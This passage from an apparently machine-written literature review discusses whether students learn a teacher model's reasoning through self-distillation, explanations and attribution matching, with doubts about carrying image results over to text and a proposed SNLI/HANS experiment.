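*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) suggests that students can also gain from the form of a teacher's behaviour. It studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that receives the correct solution in its prompt. The study replaced that solution with an unrelated problem and its solution, and concluded that most of the improvement comes from how a worked example changes the teacher's behaviour, not from access to the answer. This doesn't contradict the results on shuffled explanations, because those students trained on the mismatched text itself, while in this study the mismatched text only changed how the teacher scored the student's work. But it does mean that better reasoning after distillation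 is weak evidence that the student has learned the teacher's reasons.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. It trains one student on a teacher's answers and another on both the teacher's answers and its explanations, then changes the questions and checks which student better predicts the teacher's new answers. When the researchers used a template to turn attributions into sentences, the explanations that helped a judge model predict the teacher did not reliably help a student learn.

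### Where the image results may not apply

The image experiments give some reason to expect that matching a clean teacher's attributions would also help language models, since the argument from the two-feature example doesn't depend on the kind of input. But the method could be weaker on text, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change to a word's embedding, whereas real text changes by whole words. Jacobian matching had the same difficulty with strings of bits. The doubts about whether an attribution map reflects what a network computes also apply to text.

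A clean teacher is also harder to obtain. Researchers can replace the background of a photograph with noise, but they can't remove the overlap between two sentences without rewriting them. They could start from a large language model that does well on HANS, though it might still use other shortcuts. If the teacher and student share a base model, the teacher might also pass on a trait through text that never expresses it, which is known as subliminal learning.

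The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could train students on SNLI with attributions from two teachers that are equally accurate on ordinary pairs, only one of which fails on HANS, and then test the students on HANS. *ER-Test* (2022), which evaluates models trained to match human rationales, provides further tests on other datasets and on altered sentences. Researchers could compute the attributions by deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the teacher's output. This would suit text better than gradients, and it would work with teachers whose weights are private but whose output probabilities are available. It takes one run of the teacher per word, but researchers could save the results and reuse them for every student.
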